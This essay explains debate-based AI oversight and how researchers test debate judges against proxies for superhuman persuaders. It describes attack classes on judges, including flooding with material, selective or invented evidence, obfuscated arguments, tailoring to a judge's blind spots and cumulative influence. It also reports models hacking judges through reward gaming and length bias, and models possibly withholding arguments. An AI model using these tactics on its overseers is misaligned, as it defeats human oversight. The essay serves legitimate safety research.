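# Approximating superhuman persuaders in tests of debate judges

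## What a test of debate judges is for

Debate is a proposed way to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a model trained to imitate one, reads the arguments and decides which answer is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a training method that rewards whichever debater convinces the judge. They hoped that a judge who could not work out the answer alone would still pick the right side, because each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

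If some style of argument makes the judge accept wrong answers, debate training will reinforce that style and produce a system that is good at misleading people. Researchers test for this with judge red-teaming, in which they have an attacker argue for wrong answers and count how often the judge accepts them. The most important attacker to test against is a future system that argues better than any person or model available today. Because that system doesn't exist yet, experimenters use a weaker attacker in its place, and the acceptance rate they measure depends on which one they choose.

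### Debate and consultancy

In the 2018 design, both debaters see the question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and the judge names a winner. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. At that point the judge would side with Bob, because Bali sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion changes with each statement, so the verdict is useful only if the debate ends at a point where neither debater could change it again.

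In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and takes the judge's questions, with no opponent. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced it as a baseline for debate. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, as in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), so a judge who believes every adviser scores 50%. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) report that judges in earlier experiments did worse under consultancy than under debate, and that many of the errors with human advisers arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. Consultancy is useful for testing judges because it isolates the judge's performance, whereas a debate may end in the wrong verdict because an honest debater missed a flaw in the opponent's argument.

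### Why the best dishonest play matters

The 2018 proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, two debaters who both play as well as possible should both tell the truth, since any lie would lose. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

The condition that debaters argue as well as possible is important because the full case for an answer is an enormous tree of arguments and counterarguments, and a debate follows only one path through it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players is evidence about which opening move was best, even though the players explored almost none of the possible games. A game between beginners is much weaker evidence. If a mediocre liar loses a debate, the lie may have been refutable, or the liar may have missed the argument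 that would have won. Training makes this worse because it searches for whatever wins, so a later debater could find a winning lie that today's debaters have not thought of.

This is the difference between an average-case and a worst-case claim about a judge. An average-case claim gives the judge's accuracy over some set of questions with particular debaters. For example, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.61%. Such a result is useful for learning whether debate helps. A worst-case claim gives an upper bound on the judge's error whatever the debaters do, and averaging over cooperative or merely competent debaters cannot establish that bound.

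Debate theory aims at worst-case claims. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a protocol in which Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and Bob picks one to contest. Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is sound because most published papers on it agree, and says that two thirds of them do. If there is no majority, she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob checks one at random from those she counts as supportive, so his chance of landing on a lie is at least 1/6 ÷ 2/3, or one in four. The debate then continues on that paper, and the sub-claims get smaller until the judge can assess one. Repeating the whole debate enough times makes Bob almost certain to catch her. If Alice's case is so finely balanced that one bad paper would overturn it, Bob can point that out and she loses. The guarantee holds for each individual question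 and against any strategy Alice uses, whereas an earlier protocol, prover-estimator debate, guaranteed correct outcomes only on average over questions.

But the final step is still a judge reading one sub-claim, and the proof takes that reading as given. Li and colleagues note that all previous theoretical work on debate likewise treats human judgment as a black box that the protocol can only query. Zhang and colleagues say that such analyses treat the human's judgments as defining what is correct. So the worst case in these theorems covers everything the debaters might do except talk the judge into misreading the last sub-claim. Whether they could do that depends on people, so only experiments with judges can test it.

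### The safety case and its claim about human input

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has worked out where such experiments would fit in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Debate training is meant to make the agent honest. They define "honest" using an imagined procedure, M, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and consults a simulated human judge on every branch. Running M would take far too much computation, so debate is meant to reach M's answers with much less. This helps only if M's answers are true, and they can be no better than the judgments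 that go into them.

The sketch therefore needs a claim that human input has bounded systematic error with respect to reality. Random errors should average out over training, but a debater can learn to produce an error that recurs whenever an argument plays on the same bias. Sources of such error include limited attention, idiosyncratic prior beliefs, reasoning flaws and moral blind spots, according to *Cognitive Science*, UK AISI's page of research problems. *Confirmation Bias*, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, identifies human evaluators' own biases as a challenge for this kind of supervision. The sketch also has a companion claim that the simulated judge's systematic departure from the human it imitates is bounded.

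Buhl and colleagues propose trial debates as evidence for the claim about humans. In mathematics and other fields with checkable answers, experimenters could compare the judges' verdicts with the truth. Elsewhere, they could at least check whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether the judges show known biases. Buhl and colleagues list three doubts about this evidence: good judgment on checkable questions may not carry over to uncheckable ones, judges may have biases that no one has identified, and it is unclear how low systematic error would need to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure.

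None of those doubts concerns the debaters in the trial, which seems like a serious omission because a trial debate measures how a judge fares against the people or models who took part. UK AISI's research agenda from the same month comes closer to the problem. Learning theory typically guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error tolerance, and treats the failures as randomly scattered. The agenda points out that the worst case for safety is an advanced AI that strategically controls where the failures fall, and acknowledges that there may be reliable ways to "jailbreak" human judges.

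### Irving's ε-fraction assumption

In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of both the 2018 proposal and the safety case sketch, tried to state an assumption about judges that is weaker than "they make no systematic errors" but still strong enough to be useful. Irving models the human judge as a function H from questions to answers, with some randomness, and assumes that H is wrong on at most an ε-fraction of questions drawn from a distribution μ, without requiring anyone to know which ones.

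A debate protocol can use this. Alice tries to establish a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may also choose a set of questions, making up at most an ε-fraction under μ, and replace the human's answers to them with any answers he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that survives every such set. Her argument then holds even if the human's real errors fall on the questions where they do the most damage.

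The difficulty, as Irving acknowledges, is choosing μ. One candidate is the natural distribution, roughly the questions that humans normally receive. Another is the distribution that trained debaters induce by steering each debate towards the question that suits them. These can be very different. Suppose a judge errs on 1% of ordinary questions, and all the errors are on one unusual kind of question, such as those that depend on a certain kind of ambiguous wording. Debaters who learn to steer every dispute to the questions the judge gets wrong will face a judge who is wrong every time, even though the 1% figure is still accurate for ordinary questions. Irving observes that one can always read the induced distribution off the behavior of the trained debaters, but this is possible only once those debaters exist, and a test meant to inform the decision to train them has to come earlier.

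The 2018 paper contains a small demonstration of the shift. Irving and colleagues trained an image classifier to recognize handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. They then used it as the judge in a debate. Two debaters committed to rival labels and took turns revealing pixels of their choice, searching thousands of continuations per move with full access to the judge. The true label won 88.9% of the time. The judge's mistakes on random pixels had been spread fairly widely across the digits, but the lies that succeeded in debate were concentrated on 8 and 9, so a liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Testing the judge only on random pixels would not have revealed this weakness.

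Wei Dai raised a more basic problem in a comment on Irving's post. Irving wants assumptions about humans that experiments can verify, but Dai asked how anyone could verify ε when many of the questions a human judge would have to answer have no source of correct answers to compare against. Dai also worried that the protocol might give Bob too much power. Only a tiny fraction of all possible human answers bear on any one claim, so if Bob chooses his set after hearing the claim, he might strike out every relevant answer and leave Alice unable to prove anything.

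Irving replies to the first point with two ways to choose ε. Sometimes more effort, such as a larger team with more expertise and time, produces more accurate answers. Comparing those answers with ordinary judgments gives some information about ε, provided one knows μ, which he concedes is hard. Failing that, developers could raise ε until debate stops making progress on the task, then lower it slightly. He calls this option not amazing, which seems fair, because it finds the largest error rate that the method can guard against, and that may have little to do with people's actual error rate. The first option is better, but it catches only mistakes that extra effort corrects, so it will miss any bias that the larger team shares. Dai's objection therefore still holds for the questions on which debate would be most useful.

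A similar assumption appears in later work that tries to do without a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that one can count on one of two AI systems being truthful. They prove results for a single system whose computation is ε-robust, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers it relies on are changed. They suggest that people could make tasks robust through redundancy, by rephrasing a question or taking a majority vote. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) make the checking more efficient under the same assumption. A majority vote helps when different people make different mistakes, but not when one argument fools most of them.

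### Measured error depends on the attacker

An attacker with no skill in persuasion can still find a judge's errors by searching through many questions. Suppose a judge is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, its errors are independent, and the attacker can search through 500 questions. The chance that the judge gets all 500 right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the attacker has about a 99.3% chance of finding at least one error. With only 50 questions to search, the chance of finding an error with the same judge is about 39%.

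These figures are rough, because the calculation assumes that the attacker can recognize an error on finding one, and because real errors tend to cluster. The calculation also leaves out persuasion. If the attacker's arguments raise the judge's error rate on each question from 1% to 2%, about 250 questions are enough for the same 99.3% chance. A stronger attacker can both search more widely and argue better, and the two advantages multiply.

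A judge's error rate therefore depends on the attacker. An experiment can measure error under attack, which is the share of questions on which the judge accepts the wrong answer when a particular attacker argues for it. The target attacker is the future, stronger persuader, and the proxy attacker, or proxy, is the one available today that stands in for it. The attacker-strength gap is the difference between how often the proxy can fool a judge and how often the target attacker could fool the same judge. If a judge accepts 3% of a proxy's wrong answers, we can't tell from that figure alone whether the judge is hard to fool or the proxy is weak, even setting aside the statistical uncertainty of any finite test. There is some evidence that the gap is real. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work on four oversight games, including debate, in which the overseer's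 success rate fell under every protocol as the overseen system grew stronger.

Experimenters have four main kinds of proxy for a superhuman persuader. They can recruit skilled humans to argue for wrong answers, and UK AISI recommends human participants wherever language models cannot yet carry out a protocol. They can give the attacker information that the judge lacks, which Irving and colleagues described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". They can use best-of-N selection, sampling N arguments from a model and presenting the one that a scorer rates most persuasive. Or they can train a model by reinforcement learning to win a judge's approval, as in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). There, a deliberately weaker judge supervised a stronger model, a setup that differs in acknowledged ways from humans overseeing superhuman AI.

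## Specifying the stronger attacker and measuring attack strength

Experimenters need a description of the target attacker to judge how far a proxy falls short of it. They should write this description before choosing the proxy, because afterwards they tend to weaken it to match whoever they managed to hire or train. A useful description covers what the attacker knows, what it can find out about the judge, how much it can write and how quickly, how many arguments it can try in private before presenting one, and how many debates it takes part in. It also covers the rules that would apply to any debater, such as turn limits, the judge's time and whether an opponent replies.

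Suppose a company plans to have a future model defend its own experiments in debates, judged by staff who have graduate training and one hour per debate. A description of this attacker might list four advantages: it understands the experiments better than any judge, has read all of the judge's past verdicts, drafts thousands of candidate arguments for each turn, and argues in five hundred debates a week. A doctoral student who argues ten debates before judges she has never met has at most the first of these advantages. She might be a good proxy for superior subject knowledge, but a test with her provides little evidence about the other three.

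The debate rules need the same care. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* limited debaters to 100 words per turn to hold participants' attention. A result under that limit carries over to a stronger debater only if the real protocol keeps the limit. Without it, the stronger debater could overwhelm the judge with material, and the test would not have revealed that risk.

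### Five ways to be stronger

An attacker that knows more about the subject than the judge can pick false claims the judge can't check and answer follow-up questions about them fluently. Knowing the particular judge is a separate advantage. For example, an old friend who knows no chemistry may still know that the judge stops reading at equations. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* cites earlier research in which language models persuaded people in one-on-one conversations, especially when the models had information about the person's background and beliefs.

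*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes three further advantages. The paper is about AI agents that do safety research and the people who review it, but a reviewer deciding whether to accept a paper is in much the same position as a judge. One advantage is that agents can produce research faster and in greater volume than people can, so there are more errors in total and reviewers feel pressure to hurry.

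Search over possible arguments can also make an attacker stronger. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are the ones reviewers are worst at catching. This requires no intent to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues explicitly set aside scheming agents, meaning those that covertly pursue a goal, and the problem remains. The description of a target attacker should therefore include systems that mislead judges only because training rewarded whatever judges accepted.

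The last advantage is consistency across many debates. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe, but all rest on the same unstated assumption. Anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident. Ten people hired to lie would probably contradict one another somewhere, and a judge could notice.

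Adding judges doesn't necessarily help against a consistent attacker. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Konstantinos Voudouris, a cognitive scientist at UK AISI, proposes juries as a partial remedy for judges' systematic errors, but warns that a jury can amplify a bias its members share. If an argument independently fools each of three jurors with probability 30%, it fools the majority about 22% of the time. If that probability is 60%, it fools the majority about 65% of the time, so the jury does worse than a single juror.

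Some experimenters don't separate these advantages. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debater was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges were either people without expertise in the topic or models with lower scores on standard benchmarks. The researchers preferred a general capability gap to giving the debater hidden information because the gap covers many advantages at once, including persuasion. That seems reasonable, but when a judge errs, nobody can tell which advantage caused the error or which one to increase to get closer to the target attacker.

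### Seven attack classes

A proxy may be good at one kind of attack and incapable of another, so experimenters also need a list of attacks. The seven classes here group attacks by how they lead to a wrong verdict. This working classification draws on several sources, none of which contains it.

An attack by volume gives the judge more material than anyone could check in the time available. For example, a debater might support a claim about a bridge with 900 pages of inspection records, one of which refutes the claim, when the judge has only an hour. Long-windedness is different because it works on judges who take length as a sign of quality. In early runs for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a model playing the critic learned to write much longer critiques and won on almost all problems until the researchers imposed word limits. The researchers attribute the wins to a bias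 towards length in the judge, which was also a model.

False or selective evidence is the most ordinary class of attack. A debater who says that a drug works might cite three trials that found a benefit and omit five that found none, or might invent a fourth favorable trial. An opponent with access to the same literature can supply the missing trials, so this attack should do better in consultancy than in debate. Tests often cover only selective evidence or only false evidence. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, for example, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI debaters argue over who committed the crime in a detective story. The debaters could choose which facts to emphasize but were told not to invent any.

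An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a flaw that neither the judge nor an honest opponent can feasibly locate. For example, a sixty-step calculation might conclude that a storage tank will hold, while the opponent is confident that it won't but can't find the bad step. Buhl and colleagues' safety case lists a solution to obfuscated arguments and good human input as separate requirements, which makes sense because a better judge would not necessarily help. Irving has written that oversight experiments since the original work on the problem have been too underpowered to detect it. Finding no obfuscated arguments in a set of trial debates is therefore weak evidence that they don't matter.

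An attacker can also tailor arguments to the individual judge, for example by opening with an eyewitness account for a judge who distrusts statistics. *LLM Wardens* (2026), which proposes a third-party AI adviser to protect users from manipulation, tests personalized and non-personalized persuasion separately. Liu and colleagues used no personalization, so their results don't cover this class of attack.

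Some judges are reliable except on rare inputs that they consistently get wrong, which Voudouris calls the judge's blind spots. A historian might read dates correctly except in documents that use an older calendar. Debaters can steer a dispute towards these blind spots, as with the ambiguous wording in the earlier example.

Influence can build up over many sessions. An adviser might give a judge thirty correct, easily confirmed answers in a month, and then a wrong one that the judge no longer bothers to check. Some experiments exclude this kind of attack by design. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* gave each human judge a single debate so that one debate couldn't affect the next. It came a little closer to testing cumulative influence when some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. They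 were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance, so it remains unclear how far a belief formed in one debate carries over even to a related question.

Finally, an argument may rest on knowledge that no human or present model has. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some solutions for superhuman systems could depend on concepts or learned rules of thumb that people can't follow. For example, physicists in 1880 generally believed that light travels through an aether. If they had been shown two derivations from special relativity, one sound and one subtly wrong, they would have had little basis for choosing between them. Experimenters can't produce such arguments, but they can imitate them by recruiting judges who lack some piece of existing knowledge.

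Real attacks will mix these classes, and ordinary rhetoric such as jargon or a confident opening can accompany any of them. The classes still help with planning, because an experimenter can tabulate which proxies can carry out which attacks.

### Measuring strength

Error under attack is the measure closest to what a safety case needs. It requires questions with known answers, and it counts only the cases in which the attacker argued for a wrong answer. Overall accuracy can conceal serious damage. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* includes a consultancy experiment with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, prompted to start with either a correct or an incorrect general belief about the topic. The adviser argued for the right answer in some runs and the wrong one in others. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 51.5% to 48%. But it rose from 11% to 21%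 among judges who started with the incorrect belief, and fell from 92% to 75% among those who started with the correct one, a loss of about one judge in six.

Win rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks a given debater's answer. Elo, a rating system best known from chess, summarizes many win rates in one number per debater. A debater with a lead of d points has an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so a 200-point lead means about 76%. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gives ratings for four models that debated one another with a fifth as judge. OpenAI's o3 scored +110.7 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −88.3. That 199-point lead gives o3 an expected win rate of 76% in their debates, and it won 80%. Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 1,000 points to every debater's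 rating would change none of the predictions.

Research on persuasion often measures attitude shift. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after reading an argument, and the researcher reports the average change in percentage points. Experiments with debate judges may instead use percentage points for a change in the share of verdicts, as Liu and colleagues do. They took debates about four stories and rewrote one side's speeches to use one of four devices: excess length, jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits the weight people give to whatever they hear first. Each of 369 participants judged one debate. On average, the rewriting shifted the share of verdicts by 8.6 points towards the rewritten side, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the individual devices ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, and none was statistically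 significant alone.

That figure measures influence rather than error, because Liu and colleagues applied the devices equally often to the side accusing the real culprit. It also covers only selected attacks, since they kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

None of these measures converts directly into another. A debater that argues the right answer half the time and wins 76% of debates overall might win 98% when right and 54% when wrong, or 80% when right and 72% when wrong. The win rate and the Elo lead are the same in both cases, but the error under attack is 54% in one and 72% in the other. Attitude shift also doesn't determine how many verdicts change. If people accept a claim once their agreement reaches 50, a 10-point shift changes every verdict when it moves everyone from 45 to 55, but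 none when it moves everyone from 20 to 30.

Researchers can, however, measure how two quantities, such as Elo gap and oversight success, vary together in a given setting. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier work on four oversight games, where debate had the highest success rate at a fixed Elo gap between the overseer and the system being overseen. Such a relationship holds for the games and players that produced it. Some researchers also report how much optimization went into an argument, in nats, but this measures the attacker's effort and not the effect on the judge.

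All of these measures can be affected by factors unrelated to the attacker, such as speaking order. In Liu and colleagues' study, human judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The order was fixed within each of the four stories, so part of this difference may come from the stories. Carro and colleagues' model judge had the opposite bias, favoring whoever spoke second when debaters took turns. An experimenter who doesn't balance the order may mistake its effect for the attacker's strength.

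### How win rates can hide judge hacking

Judge hacking means winning more often by exploiting the judge's errors while being right no more often, or less often. It can be impossible to detect from win rates on assigned sides. If the experimenter assigns the wrong answer half the time, the debater is right on half of the questions however it argues, so its accuracy cannot fall as its win rate rises. Nor does the overall win rate show whether the extra wins came from explaining true answers better or from persuading the judge of false ones.

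The problem is worse when a model debates a copy of itself, because the two copies' win rates must average 50%. Training could raise the wrong side's share of wins from 20% to 40% without changing that average.

Judge hacking is easier to see when the model chooses its own answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's approval as the reward. In the version without an opponent, the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy fell. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures how closely the judge's verdicts follow the truth (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship), also fell. Judged by reward alone, the model appeared to improve throughout. When an experiment assigns sides, reporting wins separately for right and wrong answers gives much of the same protection against this mistake.

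### Attackers that hold back

A proxy may score low because it cannot persuade, or because it is under-elicited, meaning that it can persuade but is not arguing at full strength. One likely cause of under-elicitation is training for honesty. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* required its debaters to keep to a line of argument that fitted their assigned side, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position and differ only in wording.

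More worryingly, a model might withhold an argument strategically. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk hosted by the research organization FAR.AI, considers a model that does well on every training problem but knows of a counterargument, or a slightly different input, that would change its behavior. The speaker thinks that finding such cases efficiently would require tools that search inside the model. This matters for debate because Buhl and colleagues' safety case requires an exploration guarantee, some assurance that training has not left important behavior untried.

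An experiment by Carro and colleagues is relevant to milder forms of holding back. They asked four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 300 moral and opinion questions, five times each, and took the most frequent answer as the model's belief. They then reworded the questions and discarded any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. Every pair of models debated every question, with three turns each of about 200 words, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged the debates. In the simultaneous format, each debater argued both sides.

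All four models had higher Elo ratings when they argued for what they believed. In the turn-taking format, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost level with o3 when both argued for their beliefs, but its overall rating was 6.0, compared with o3's 107.6, because it did so much worse when arguing against its beliefs. If the effect is real, judge red-teaming would use each model in its weakest role, since the attacker argues for answers it presumably believes are false. A future debater trained only to win might not have that weakness.

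But another explanation seems at least as likely. If debaters and judge mostly share the same moral views, debaters will win more often when arguing for their beliefs even if they try equally hard on both sides. For example, one question asks whether a personal trainer should claim more certifications than he has. A model that argues for its belief that he shouldn't is defending the side almost any judge would favor. The judge picked the same answer in 84.5% of simultaneous debates on a given question, whichever debater defended it, and Carro and colleagues infer that the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part.

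Two results fit that explanation better than lack of effort. When GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments by the same model on the same question, it rated those against the model's beliefs as clearer, more relevant and better supported. When the models could choose a side, they switched to the judge's side far more often if they were told the judge was someone who disagreed with them than if they were told nothing about the judge. The switching looks like an attempt to win, but it doesn't show that tailoring arguments to the judge works, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and never played the person described.

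A better test of under-elicitation would use factual questions on which the judge has no initial leaning and vary the debater's effort while keeping the model the same. If a more forceful prompt or a little training in persuasion sharply raises error under attack, the original score understated what the model could do. If nothing raises it, the model is more likely to be incapable of doing better, but a model that deliberately withholds its best arguments would produce the same result.

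## Human debaters and professional persuaders as attackers

People were the first proxy for superhuman persuaders because AI systems in 2019 could not debate well enough in ordinary language. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell argued that research on judges should not wait for better AI systems. They proposed debates in which people play both debaters and the judge, so that researchers could study the human side of debate without training a model.

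Irving and Askell wanted to know whether the winning strategy for a given task and judge is an honest one. Honesty may win only because the liars are unskilled, so the two researchers suggested training the debaters, letting them practice against one another, and selecting those who win most often. They conceded that even then, a better strategy might exist.

Human liars also have handicaps that an AI system might lack. Irving and Askell built a game in which two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and one debater lies about it. A judge could ruin the game by giving each debater 15 seconds to name as many details as possible, because people struggle to invent details that quickly. Experts such as biologists may know far more than the judge but still be bad at constructing a coherent false account, because they were trained to get things right. Irving and Askell thought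 that experts in law, politics and philosophy might be exceptions.

### How human debaters found the obfuscated argument

A team at OpenAI took up the proposal in the second half of 2019. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues write in *Writeup* that the team aimed to get correct answers out of experts when the evaluator is not an expert. Most of the debates were about physics puzzles with counterintuitive answers. Debaters assigned the wrong answer avoided precise replies, steered away from the weak parts of their case, or said something ambiguous and decided later what it had meant. The team changed the rules to block each tactic. To counter ambiguity, for example, they designed a form of cross-examination for AI debaters in which the opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when it made a statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate has gone since, so a debater who later changes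 what the statement meant will contradict the copy.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described a tactic they could not block, the obfuscated argument. They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number known to be a product of smaller primes, although nobody has published them. The honest debater says that the number has smaller prime factors and supports this with the result of a primality test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X.

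At least one of those claims must be false. But the honest debater can't say which without knowing roughly where the factors lie, and anyone who could reliably answer such questions could factor the number. If the debate continues on one of the claims, the dishonest debater can split that claim's range in two, and the honest debater again can't say which half contains a factor. Almost every small range contains no factor, so almost every claim the judge checks is true. Meanwhile, the dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof has a mistake nobody can locate, so the judge hears a long argument and the same accusation from each side.

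Spot checks don't help much. If one step in 1,000 is wrong and the judge has time to check 20, the chance of finding it is 2%.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a judge, because the honest debater could explain why a flaw in the proof would be easier to find than the factors. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart, partly because the honest ones were also long. Two honest arguments, each less than half written out, already had about 30 steps each, and the debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. An argument with 30 independent steps has about a 29% chance of being right if each step is 96% likely to be right, and about a 74% chance if each is 99% likely. The judge would therefore need to distinguish very high confidence from slightly lower confidence on each step, and Barnes and Christiano doubt that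 this is reasonable to ask.

Irving and others had raised the general problem in theory years earlier. The debates showed that a person could construct such arguments in ordinary language and, as far as the team could tell, could do so for every physics question they were studying. The experiments were small, and the benefit to a liar was less clear in free-form debate because simpler tactics were available. The results are good evidence that the attack exists but weak evidence of how often it would work.

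### Paying people to argue for wrong answers

Later experimenters hired attackers from outside the research team. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) advertised a writing job on the freelancing site Upwork and received 112 applications. They invited 26 applicants to a paid trial, rated the arguments of the 24 who finished it, and hired the best 14. The writers read short stories and argued for assigned answers to questions about them. They earned $18 per story, plus 10 cents each time a judge chose a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one. The larger bonus gave them a reason to work on defending wrong answers, which was harder.

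The judges were 194 crowd workers who had 90 seconds with each story. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had passed both of the researchers' tests for being tempting. Judges answered those questions correctly 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with quotations chosen by the writers, and 71.7% with both the quotations and the arguments. The arguments did not help, and nearly a quarter of the judges surveyed said they chose to ignore them. Every ten extra words in an argument raised the rate at which judges chose its answer by about 1.2 percentage points.

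This was a weak test of attackers, because neither writer saw the other's argument or had to answer a challenge. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments. Judges again did about equally well with and without the debate.

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Julian Michael and colleagues looked for people with practice at winning arguments. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, about half the team according to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. Debaters could read a story that the judge saw only in quotations. The judge could ask questions and extend the debate for as many rounds as they wanted.

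A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability the judge gave the debater's answer. Raising the judge's confidence in a wrong answer from 20% to 40% therefore earned one point, as did raising it from 40% to 80%, so a liar who expected to lose still had a reason to keep arguing. The researchers kept separate leaderboards for honest and dishonest debating. They also held back each speech until both debaters had finished, because liars often took longer and the delay would have revealed who was lying.

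Judges were right in 84% of the 154 human debates and 74% of the 96 human consultancies. They were wrong 40% of the time when a human adviser argued for the wrong answer, compared with 13% when OpenAI's GPT-4 did. If about half of the human consultancies were dishonest, the 40% figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, but the difference between humans and GPT-4 is still probably too large to be chance. GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as densely as people did and often repeated quotations. Michael and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness and honesty may also have made it worse at lying, and that a better prompt might have helped.

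In 2023, people were clearly the stronger proxy for a dishonest adviser. The debate figures are harder to interpret because a verdict depends on both debaters. Judges' error rate was 16% in human debates and 22% in GPT-4 debates, even though the people were better liars. Presumably they were also better at answering lies. An experimenter who wants to measure an attacker in debate should change the attacker but keep the same honest opponent.

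Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed strong strategies or given up too easily. If debaters find a winning dishonest strategy once in 1,000 attempts, the chance of seeing it in 154 debates is only about 14%.

### Expert persuaders against current AI

By 2026, AI had overtaken expert humans in at least one kind of persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four preregistered experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The first three measured how far a text conversation with a human or AI persuader shifted listeners' attitudes on UK policy stances. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political, and the persuader's effect is the difference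 in final agreement between the two groups, adjusted for listeners' initial agreement.

The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. All had instructions to persuade by providing information, the strategy an earlier study had found most effective.

Hackenburg and colleagues used five classes of human persuader, though one consisted of debaters who returned after coaching. To find talented amateurs, they held a four-round tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 crowd workers had 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of listeners. They invited roughly the top 10% to the main experiment. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted to argue for the policy stances on which they expected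 to be most persuasive. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

| Persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift against control (points) | AI's pooled lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament-selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
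| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | Issues 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Everyone except the random laypeople competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The selected laypeople and the debaters also earned £15 per conversation multiplied by the ratio of their persuasive effect to the AI's, so someone half as persuasive as the AI received £7.50 per conversation.

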